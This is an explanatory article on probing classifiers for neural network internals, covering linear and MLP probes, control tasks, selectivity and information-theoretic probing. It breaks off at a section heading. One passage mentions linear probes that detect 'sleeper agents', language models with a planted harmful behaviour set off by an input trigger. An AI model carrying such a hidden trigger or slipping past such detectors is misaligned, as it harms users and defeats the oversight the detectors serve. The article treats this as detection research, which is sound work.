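# Probe complexity, apparent task difficulty and the comparison of models by probing

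## What a probe measures and what its score depends on

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to find out what those activations contain. The network has already learned another task, such as predicting the next word of a text or naming the object in a photograph, and it stays unchanged while the probe learns. If the probe can predict a property of the input (such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense) from the activations alone, researchers usually conclude that the network represents that property. Many also compare networks by their probe scores and conclude that the network with the higher score has the better representation.

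The idea of probing came from neuroscience, where researchers had been training classifiers on brain recordings since the early 2000s (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing artificial neural networks*). Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces its use in language processing to two 2015 papers on predicting grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes are still among the most widely used tools for analysing representations. A probe is itself trained, so its score depends on what it managed to learn as well as on what the network computed.

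### The procedure

Part-of-speech tagging makes a convenient example, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran it on ELMo, a language model of the time. The steps are these:

1. Freeze the network, so that none of its weights can change.
2. Feed it sentences and record, for each word, the vector of activations at one chosen layer. This vector is the representation.
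3. Pair each vector with a label. Here the labels are 45 part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of annotated English.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the vector. Hewitt and Liang had about 40,000 sentences for this.
5. Test the classifier on sentences that it did not see in training, and report its accuracy.

Freezing the network's weights keeps the probe's training from changing the representations being measured. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The comparison is not exact, because a thermometer comes calibrated and a probe has to learn its scale from labelled examples.

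Belinkov writes the score as a function of the probe, the network, the dataset used to train the network, and the dataset used to train and test the probe. The score also depends on how the probe is trained, which this list omits. If we take the trained network as given, the network and its training data affect the score only through the vectors the network produces. The score then depends on those vectors (the representation), the probe family (the set of classifiers from which training picks one), the probe's training data and the training procedure.

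### Linear probes and MLP probes

A linear probe takes the representation $h$ and computes

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ holds one row of weights per class and $b$ one constant per class. Each class gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The boundary between any two classes is always flat: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three.

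An MLP probe (multilayer perceptron) puts at least one hidden layer in between:

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

The function $g$ works on each number separately. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. This allows the probe's boundaries to bend, and with more hidden units they can bend in more places.

A probe family's capacity is the range of labellings it can fit, including arbitrary ones. Capacity usually grows with the number of weights. For a representation of 1,000 numbers and 45 tags, a linear probe has 45,000 weights, while an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units (the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments) has a little over a million. A linear probe can still have high capacity. Given 500 training examples in 1,000 dimensions, for example, it can normally fit any labels, even random ones. Alain and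 Bengio faced this problem with the early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier, which have a few million activations each. They worried that probes on so many inputs would overfit, so they kept a random 1,000 activations per layer. They acknowledged that this favoured layers with only 4,000 activations over one with 426,320, and that they had found no fair solution.

Regularisation covers the ways of holding a probe back from using all its capacity. Hewitt and Liang tried several:

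- a limit on the rank of $W$, which forces a linear probe to read only a few directions of the representation, or a smaller hidden layer for an MLP probe;
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights;
- dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training;
- fewer training sentences (roughly 10% or 1% of the full set);
- early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps.

Weight decay has a particularly clean form in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which looks for word identity and inflection in language models. Its linear probe fits the labels by least squares instead of softmax, and the best weights come straight out of a formula:

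$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $X$ contains the training representations, $Y$ contains the labels, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero. Two groups that both report "a linear probe" may have used different losses, penalties and amounts of data, so their scores may differ even on the same network.

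### Exclusive or

A toy example shows how much a task's difficulty can depend on the pairing of probe and representation. The representation consists of two features, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1. The label is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1, a rule called exclusive or (XOR).

| $a$ | $b$ | Label | $a+b$ | $a+b-2ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
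| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 0 |

A linear probe outputs "yes" when $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ is above zero. Getting both "yes" cases right requires $w_1 + c > 0$ and $w_2 + c > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. Getting both "no" cases right requires $c \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$. These two sums contradict each other, so the probe must get at least one case wrong. A probe that outputs "yes" whenever $a + b$ exceeds 0.5 gets the other three right, so the best linear probe scores 75%.

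An MLP probe with two hidden units can get all four cases right. One unit computes $\max(0, a+b)$, the other computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$, and the output layer subtracts twice the second from the first. The results are 0, 1, 1, 0.

Adding the product $ab$ to the representation as a third number gives it no new information, because $ab$ can be computed from $a$ and $b$. But a linear probe now scores 100%, because the weighted sum $a + b - 2ab$ equals the labels 0, 1, 1, 0. The task has gone from apparently hard to trivial, although the labels and the information are the same. Someone who saw only the two linear scores would probably conclude, wrongly, that the three-number representation contains information that the two-number one lacks.

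The training data can change the score just as much. The figure of 75% assumes that the four cases are equally common. If both features are on together in only one input in fifty, a linear probe on the original two numbers can miss that case and still score 98%. If the training data leave that case out, a linear probe can score 100% on them, but by the inequalities above, every linear probe that fits the other three cases perfectly must get the fourth wrong.

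The training procedure affects the score even here. Suppose the four cases are equally common and the linear probe is trained by minimising cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss is lowest when the weights are all zero, and the probe then gives every case a probability of one half. The trained probe therefore performs at chance, although another linear probe would score 75%.

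Real networks may well contain the extra number. In the discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), the experimenter reports that linear probes on a language model could read off the XOR of many pairs of features, including pairs with no plausible use, such as "has_true" and "has_banana". Nobody in the thread was certain why. One commenter suggested that the network computes $a$ slightly differently depending on whether $b$ is on, and that in a space with so many dimensions, a small systematic difference is enough for a probe. If that is right, a linear probe can succeed at XOR even if the network never learned to compute it.

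### The case for linear probes and the reply

Alain and Bengio wanted to know how a network's layers prepare its final answer. The last step of an image classifier is a linear classifier, so a linear probe on an earlier layer measures how close that layer is to the form the last step needs. They illustrated why "computational convenience matters" with a photograph of a lion beside a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. The dump contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion in time.

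Their results on ResNet-50, another image classifier, are consistent with this. Linear probes sorting images into 1,000 classes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first block of layers and 31% after the sixteenth and last block. The error fell almost without interruption in between. Later layers cannot hold more information about the image than earlier ones, so the information became easier for a linear classifier to use. However, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image before probing, and the number of channels grows from 256 in the first block to 2,048 in the last, so the last probe had eight times as many weights as the first. Probe size cannot explain all of the improvement, because the error still fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024 channels each, but it could explain some of the rest.

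Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason for using linear probes. Training one with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so any local minimum is a global minimum, and two careful researchers should reach the same loss. MLP probes don't offer this guarantee. Colleagues had repeatedly suggested using them, but Alain and Bengio thought it premature.

A network can also make a task easier for a linear probe without any training. In a small, untrained digit classifier, the probes' error dropped from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer. The random layers had mixed the pixels into new combinations, and some of these happened to be useful, like the product $ab$.

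However, a representation might encode useful properties in nonlinear form, which a linear probe would miss. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, designed ten probing tasks for sentence representations with this possibility in mind, and built training sets of 100,000 sentences per task so that they could train MLP probes with many parameters. Ivanova and colleagues object that researchers often defend the linear probe as a stand-in for whatever part of the network uses the representation next, but in most language networks the next layer is nonlinear. The argument from the linear last step of an image classifier works when the probe predicts the same classes as the network. It is much weaker for parts of speech, because a language model has no final linear step that outputs them.

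Neuroscientists have had the same argument about brain recordings. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) concludes that few research goals require a linear mapping, and that researchers often use linearity as a proxy for low complexity, which they would do better to measure directly. But *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a probe with no limits on its complexity may carry out computations that nothing downstream in the system performs. A common compromise, used in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, is to train both linear and MLP probes and treat the gap between their scores as a sign of how linearly the network encodes the property. This is reasonable as long as the MLP probe has enough data to show its advantage. With too little data, it can overfit and close the gap for reasons unrelated to the encoding.

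### Present, easy to extract, in use

Belinkov notes that papers describe good probe scores in terms of "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these terms. Much of the confusion clears up if we ask separately whether a property is present in the representation, whether it is easy to extract, and whether the network uses it.

The weakest claim is that a property is present, meaning that some function, however complicated, can recover it. The natural tool for testing this claim is a probe with no limit on its capacity. The drawback, which neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina", is that a powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the retina's signals even though the retina does not recognise objects. A low score is even harder to interpret than a high one, because the property may be absent or the probe may be too weak to find it. Barez and colleagues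 therefore list "not encoded" among the conclusions that a low score cannot support.

Ease of extraction only makes sense relative to a stated probe family and amount of data. Conneau and colleagues trained a network to compress a sentence into a single vector and then reproduce the sentence from it, a task that should force the vector to retain the words. Their MLP probe predicted the length of the sentence with 99.1% accuracy. Its accuracy in identifying which of 1,000 words the sentence contained was only 17.5%, compared with 88.8% when the probe was applied to a network of the same design with random weights. They guessed that the trained network stored the words in some complex form that their probe could not easily read. So even an MLP probe can fail to extract information that is present, and the network with the higher score may not be the one that holds more information.

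Probe scores alone do not show whether the network uses the property, which is a causal question. Some researchers have hoped that linear probes would come close to showing this, reasoning that a simple probe can find only what the network has represented explicitly for itself. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes this as the usual argument for linear probes, in a debate that is still open. Ivanova and colleagues remark that nobody had shown it systematically. Belinkov cites some evidence for a link from Lovering and colleagues, who found that networks tended to act on the properties that were easier to extract. He also cites contrary evidence from his own experiment with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained networks on data in which a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task, and probes could still learn to predict it.

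Answering the causal question takes an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced, researchers train a linear probe, take the direction $w$ that it reads, and remove that direction from the representation:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Elazar and colleagues remove the information a probe uses to detect a property, repeat this with new probes to remove more of it, and then check whether the network gets worse at its own task. They found that a high probe score did not necessarily mean a large drop in performance. Barez and colleagues caution that even no drop would not prove that the property was unused, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

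None of this matters for some uses of probes, such as alarms, which only need the warning sign to be present and readable. MacDiarmid and colleagues built linear detectors for "sleeper agents", language models with a planted harmful behaviour that a trigger in the input sets off. The detectors separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, scoring over 99% on a measure where chance is 50%. Barez and colleagues consider such alarms a legitimate use of probes, but they would not accept probe results as an evaluation of whether a model is safe.

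## Control tasks: separating what the probe learned from what the representation holds

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that a network with random weights can score almost as well under a probe as a trained one. They trained LSTMs, language networks that read a text word by word, on tasks including predicting the next word, translating English into German, and reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding). Their baseline was an untrained LSTM with random starting weights. They trained the probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, to predict Penn Treebank part-of-speech tags, using all the available sentences, 10% of them, or 1%.

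| Probe's training data | Random weights | Autoencoder | Best trained network | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8% | 93.1% | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 90.6% | 90.3% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| 1% | 74.5% | 82.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

The network columns give the result for the better of each network's two LSTM layers, and the autoencoder was trained on 15 million sentences. The lookup table ignores context and gives each word its most frequent tag. The random network came within 3.2 points of the best trained network with all the data, but with 1% it fell 20 points behind and did worse than the lookup table. It also narrowly beat the autoencoder on the full set but lost to it by almost eight points on the smallest.

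Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on many examples learns to recognise the neighbouring words from the random network's activations and then memorises which tags go with which combinations of words. To check this, they trained probes to name the word a few places before or after the current one, choosing from about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes did better on the random network than on any trained network. The trained networks preserved word identity less well but still gave better tagging results, so Zhang and Bowman concluded that these networks had learned something about syntax.

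Probing an untrained network shows how accurate a probe can be when the network has learned nothing, but not how much the same probe memorises when it is applied to a trained network. Hewitt and Liang measured this memorisation by keeping the trained network and changing the labels.

### One random label per word

Their method starts from the vocabulary. Each word type (a distinct word, however often it occurs) gets one of the 45 tags at random, and every occurrence of the word then carries that tag. Hewitt and Liang illustrate this with two sentences:

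| Sentence 1 | The | cat | ran | quickly | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | adverb | punctuation |
| Control label | 10 | 37 | 10 | 15 | 3 |

| Sentence 2 | The | dog | ran | after | ! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | determiner | noun | past-tense verb | preposition | punctuation |
| Control label | 10 | 15 | 10 | 42 | 42 |

"Ran" has label 10 both times. "The" has the same label by coincidence, which is unavoidable when thousands of words share 45 labels. Grammar doesn't predict the label, since "cat" and "dog" are both nouns but have different labels. To label "dog" correctly, a probe has to identify the word from its representation and have memorised its label during training.

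Hewitt and Liang draw a value $C(v)$ once for each word type $v$ and label the $i$-th word in a sentence with $C(x_i)$. They draw the values in proportion to how often the real tags occur, so that guessing is about equally accurate on both tasks. The best possible score on the control task is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus a small amount for correct guesses on the rest.

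It matters that the labels are random per word type and not per occurrence. If "ran" got a new random label each time, no probe could beat chance on new sentences, and test accuracy would reveal nothing about its capacity. A fixed label gives the probe something to memorise that still holds in the test sentences. Selectivity is then the difference between two test accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

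In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, a lookup table that gives each word its usual tag reaches about 90% accuracy on this task. A probe that can memorise word types well could therefore do the same with any representation that lets it tell the words apart, even if the representation holds nothing about grammar.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran their main experiments on ELMo's first layer. Their default probes, including the MLP with 1,000 hidden units, used no dropout and no limit on rank.

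| Part-of-speech probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout of 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The six probes' accuracies are within half a point of each other on the real task but up to 29 points apart on the control task. The default MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the default linear probe, and Hewitt and Liang point out that its greater capacity may explain this gain. Adding a second hidden layer makes almost no difference to any of these results.

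The number of weights in a probe is a poor guide to how much it can memorise. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, the rank-10 linear probe and the MLP with 10 hidden units both have 10,450 weights and differ only in the ReLU that the MLP has between its two sets of weights. Yet the MLP scores 16.6 points higher on the control task. It also scores higher on that task than the default linear probe, which has more than four times as many weights.

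Limiting a probe's rank or number of hidden units was the best way to restrain it for part-of-speech tagging, because this barely reduced accuracy. Weight decay worked as well, but only at some settings, and Hewitt and Liang saw no obvious way to know the right one in advance. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on this task, but part of that gain must be automatic. With fewer training sentences, more of the test words are missing from the training data, so the probe cannot have learned their random labels.

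Dropout, the most popular method at the time, did not reliably make MLP probes more selective. Early stopping made little difference in part-of-speech tagging either. A likely reason is that both methods discourage a probe from learning quirks of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones, whereas a control-task rule such as "dog has label 15" carries over perfectly. As Hewitt and Liang note, a small gap between training and test accuracy therefore does not show that a probe is selective.

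The second task was dependency edge prediction, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically (for an adjective, usually its noun). In the control version, each word type has one of three fixed behaviours: it attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of words by $h_j^\top A h_i$, with one matrix $A$ for all pairs.

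| Dependency probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, dropout of 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear, weight decay of 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, weight decay of 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
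| MLP, two hidden layers of 50 units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(Hewitt and Liang's running text gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, but according to their table that figure belongs to the version with dropout.)

The choice of probe is harder on this task. The MLPs are more accurate, and one of them remains more accurate than every bilinear probe even after tuning for selectivity, so a bilinear probe probably cannot extract some of the information about sentence structure. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be the right choice in such cases. The table also shows an exception to their verdict on dropout, which gave the bilinear probe more than twice the selectivity that their hand-picked weight-decay setting did, with accuracy only 0.6 points lower.

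Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of ten linear probes and ten MLP probes on part-of-speech tagging. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where "rental" counts as an adjective. But they often tagged singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detects signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combines them itself. If so, the probe constructs the resulting category, and finding that category in the output is little evidence that ELMo represents it.

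### Two layers in opposite orders

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained LSTM that took ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Representation | Linear, real | Linear, control | Linear, selectivity | MLP, real | MLP, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
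| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With both probes, layer 1 has higher accuracy but lower selectivity than layer 2. Hewitt and Liang explain that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the input word vectors. A probe on layer 1 can then use word identity as a shortcut to the part of speech, while a probe on layer 2 has to rely more on what the network has computed from context. The results for the untrained LSTM fit this explanation. Layer 2's control accuracy is more than ten points lower than the untrained LSTM's, so the shortcut is much less available in layer 2. Someone looking only at part-of-speech accuracy might miss this difference and conclude that layer 2 has learned nothing about parts of speech, because it scores barely higher than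 the untrained LSTM with the linear probe (96.6 against 96.3) and slightly lower with the MLP.

This account is plausible, but the control task shows only that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, not that the probe used word identity to tag parts of speech. A layer might represent both word identity and part of speech very clearly, and the clear representation of word identity would then lower its selectivity. Hewitt and Liang offer the explanation as an alternative hypothesis and leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

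The pattern is also less uniform than they suggest. They describe layer 2 as more selective with every probe, but on dependency edges their bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2. This 0.5-point gap is best treated as a tie, because the accuracy of the default bilinear probe on layer 1 differs by 0.7 points between two of their tables (89.0 and 89.7). Layer 1 leads by 5.2 points on accuracy.

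### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the labels are random. The probe still has to identify each word from its representation, however, and some representations make this easier than others. In the comparison above, the linear probe's control accuracy ranged from 65.2 to 75.7, although the probe family was the same throughout.

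Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on the 2019 language model GPT-2. They used a linear probe, an MLP probe and a third method that has no separate classifier. For the third method, they trained a sequence of 200 vectors to put in front of the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. They then repeated all three on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

| Method | Real, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real, random GPT-2 | Control, random GPT-2 |
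|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy does not depend on the probe alone, since it fell from one copy of GPT-2 to the other with all three methods. Prompting is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best by its score on the random network, where it barely beats the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. The linear probe does better than the MLP by both measures, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the linear probe read only the last layer and the MLP read a learned mixture of all of them.

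Random weights made word identity harder to read in GPT-2 and easier to read in the LSTMs. So low control accuracy may mean that the probe is weak, that the network has discarded word identity, or that its activations are too disordered for a probe to find it. A difference in selectivity between two probes on the same layer reflects the probes and their training, because the representation is the same. When one kind of probe is used on two layers or two networks, any of these causes may contribute to the difference.

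### A difference without a unit

Selectivity gives equal weight to a point of real-task accuracy and a point of control-task accuracy, and nothing justifies that weighting. A hypothetical probe with 80% on the real task and 30% on the control task would have a selectivity of 50, far above anything in the tables here, but few people would choose it over one with 97% and 64%. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by looking at both numbers and choosing their settings by hand. Percentage points can also make changes near 100% accuracy look too small. A fall from 97.2% to 96.6% looks negligible beside a gain of 5.4 points in selectivity, but it means about a fifth more mistakes.

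The scores on the two tasks are also hard to compare because the tasks differ in kind. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that a control task removes all ambiguity from language, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned weights. The default MLP's negative selectivity on dependency edges is hard to interpret for this reason. The probe learned three arbitrary behaviours slightly better than it learned English grammar, but the two results have no common measure.

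Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to put selectivity on a firmer footing by replacing accuracy with cross-entropy. Let $T$ be the real tags, $R$ the representation, $p$ the true probabilities of the tags given the representation, and $q$ the probabilities that the probe assigns. The probe's loss is then

$$H(p, q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

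$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tags without the representation. The mutual information, $I(T;R)$, is how much of that uncertainty the representation can remove. The last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits closely, and Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two explanations.

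The same equation holds for the control task, whose quantities get the subscript $c$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$H(p_c, q_c) - H(p, q) = I(T;R) - \big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(p_c \,\|\, q_c)\big] + \text{constant}$$

If the probe fits both tasks equally well, the bracketed term is zero and the difference in loss measures the information in the representation, up to a constant. Pimentel and colleagues had proposed an alternative criterion that randomises the representations and keeps the real labels. Zhu and Rudzicz show that the error in this criterion has the same form, and conclude that the two methods are equivalent when the randomisation is perfect.

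The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, so that $I(c(T);R)$ is constant. Word-type control tasks do not meet this assumption. Once Hewitt and Liang have drawn their labels, each word determines its label, and the word can largely be recovered from the representation. Otherwise, a linear probe could not reach 71% on the control task. The proof therefore describes an idealised control task and omits the dependence on the representation that Li and colleagues measured.

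Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the criteria in practice, on part-of-speech tagging in English, French and Spanish with multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by each criterion. The two criteria led to similar rules of thumb, favouring a little weight decay, at least 24,000 training steps, and one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units rather than a much larger probe. Both also favoured such a probe over one with no hidden layer, so the linear probe's advantage on ELMo did not hold here.

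The Spearman correlations between the two rankings are only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14 in the three languages, although Zhu and Rudzicz say that the rankings "highly agree". (A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.) They argue that these values match the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, but those are also very low, between 0.06 and 0.18. The more natural conclusion is that ranking probes by selectivity gives almost unrelated orders when selectivity is measured in accuracy and in cross-entropy. The case for agreement rests on the derivation and the rules of thumb, and the choice of unit seems to matter more than the choice of criterion. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), use the same control task with a different unit, the number of bits needed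 to transmit the labels.

### Shortcuts other than word identity

A control task built on word types can only detect memorisation by word type. It cannot detect whether a probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words, which was Zhang and Bowman's worry, because a word's control label does not depend on its neighbours. The original method still suits part-of-speech tagging, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to a tagging dataset of African languages. Other tasks allow different shortcuts, so they need different controls.

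*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to positions in a text. Its probes take a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning and predict whether copying that state into another run of the model, called patching, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for words. A second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this second control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random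 negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

Many recent studies cite Hewitt and Liang for a control that works differently. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without mentioning word types. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, leaving no rule to memorise. On a task with a baseline of 50%, its control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%. This is a useful check that the test labels have not leaked into the training. But any probe whose training and test data are properly separate should score near the baseline on this control, however large its capacity, so "selectivity" in this sense is just accuracy above the baseline.

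A probe can beat a random-label control and still get most of its score from a shortcut. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) looks for dependencies between an AI agent's calls to outside tools. A probe on activations and position together reached an AUROC of 0.869, about 0.3 above the best of 200 runs with random labels (0.572). However, position alone reached 0.792, and the activations' advantage over a set of surface features was only 0.039, with a confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.063. The activations seem to contribute something, but far less than the random-label control suggests. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise pairs shuffled labels with a classifier that uses only the words of the text.

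Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, uses both kinds of control to look for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training and therefore scores too high. The probe is trained to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model presumably never saw. If it succeeds, it may be because the model saw the suspect questions in training, or only because the two sets differ as texts. Braun therefore requires a run with random labels, which exposes errors in the procedure, and the strongest classifier he can build from surface features, such as character sequences, length, punctuation and the text's predictability under an independent model.

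One half of WikiMIA, a dataset that contamination researchers often use, is older than the other. The surface classifier told the halves apart with a balanced accuracy of about 0.86 (chance is 0.5), so no probe result on that dataset can count as evidence of contamination. A random-label control would not have revealed this, because assigning labels at random removes the age difference between the two groups along with every other difference. On two parts of the Pile, a large collection of training text, the surface classifier scored at chance.

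Braun first tried subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's, much as Hewitt and Liang's selectivity subtracts control accuracy. In simulations without contamination, this raised a false alarm 3% of the time when the surface classifier had 96 features and 99% of the time when it had 1,200. The extra features lowered the surface classifier's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.57, which made the probe look better by comparison. Selectivity has the same weakness, since anything that makes the control task harder to learn raises it, even if accuracy on the real task stays the same.

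His remedy was to compare layers with each other, using weights $w_\ell$ that add up to zero:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - A_{\text{surface}}) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell$$

$A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$. The surface classifier's accuracy is the same for every layer, so it cancels, and the false alarms fell to between 0% and 2.5%. The test now measures whether the two sets become easier to separate in deeper layers. But surface differences can be easier to read at some depths than at others, so Braun had to estimate that pattern from the reference questions and subtract it. The estimate was noisier than the test itself. One result on a deliberately contaminated model had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for the noise. In the end he found no evidence of contamination in any model, including one whose developers had put the test questions into its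 training data 50 times.

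## Information that is present and information that is easy to extract

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to argue against probes that are too powerful. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that researchers should always use the probe that predicts best, however complex it is. The same reasoning awkwardly implies that a perfect probe would give almost every language model the same score.

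### The argument for the best-performing probe

The argument needs two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a label $T$ is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

A label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that is always "yes" has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation $R$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

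$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Nobody can calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because the true probabilities $p(t \mid r)$ are unknown. A probe supplies its own probabilities, $q(t \mid r)$, and its cross-entropy is the average of $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$ over the labelled examples. Zhu and Rudzicz used an equation in which this cross-entropy equals $H(T \mid R)$ plus the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, which is never negative and is zero only if the probe's probabilities match the true ones. The cross-entropy is therefore an upper bound on $H(T \mid R)$, and subtracting it from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the information that $R$ holds about $T$. In English, for example, part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on multilingual BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. Apart from sampling error, BERT must therefore hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker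 probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would show only that BERT holds at least 3.11 bits.

The full argument goes as follows:

1. Probing aims to find out how much information a representation carries about a label.
2. Mutual information is the right measure of this.
3. A probe's expected cross-entropy on new data can overstate the remaining uncertainty but never understate it.
4. Of two probes on the same representation, the one with the lower cross-entropy therefore gives the better estimate.
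5. The probe's size plays no part in any of this, so there is no reason to prefer a small probe.

Steps 3 and 4 are mathematics, and step 5 follows if we accept steps 1 and 2. The rule also excludes probes that have only memorised quirks of their training examples, because they will have a high cross-entropy on new ones. Memorising which tag goes with which word does help on new sentences, but Pimentel and colleagues don't object to this, since people who know a language have memorised its words too.

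Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. On this account the question is a false dichotomy, because no probe can learn to predict the tag from a representation that contains no information about it. The first two premises are the ones open to dispute, and the next result gives a strong reason to doubt them.

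### Why every model ties

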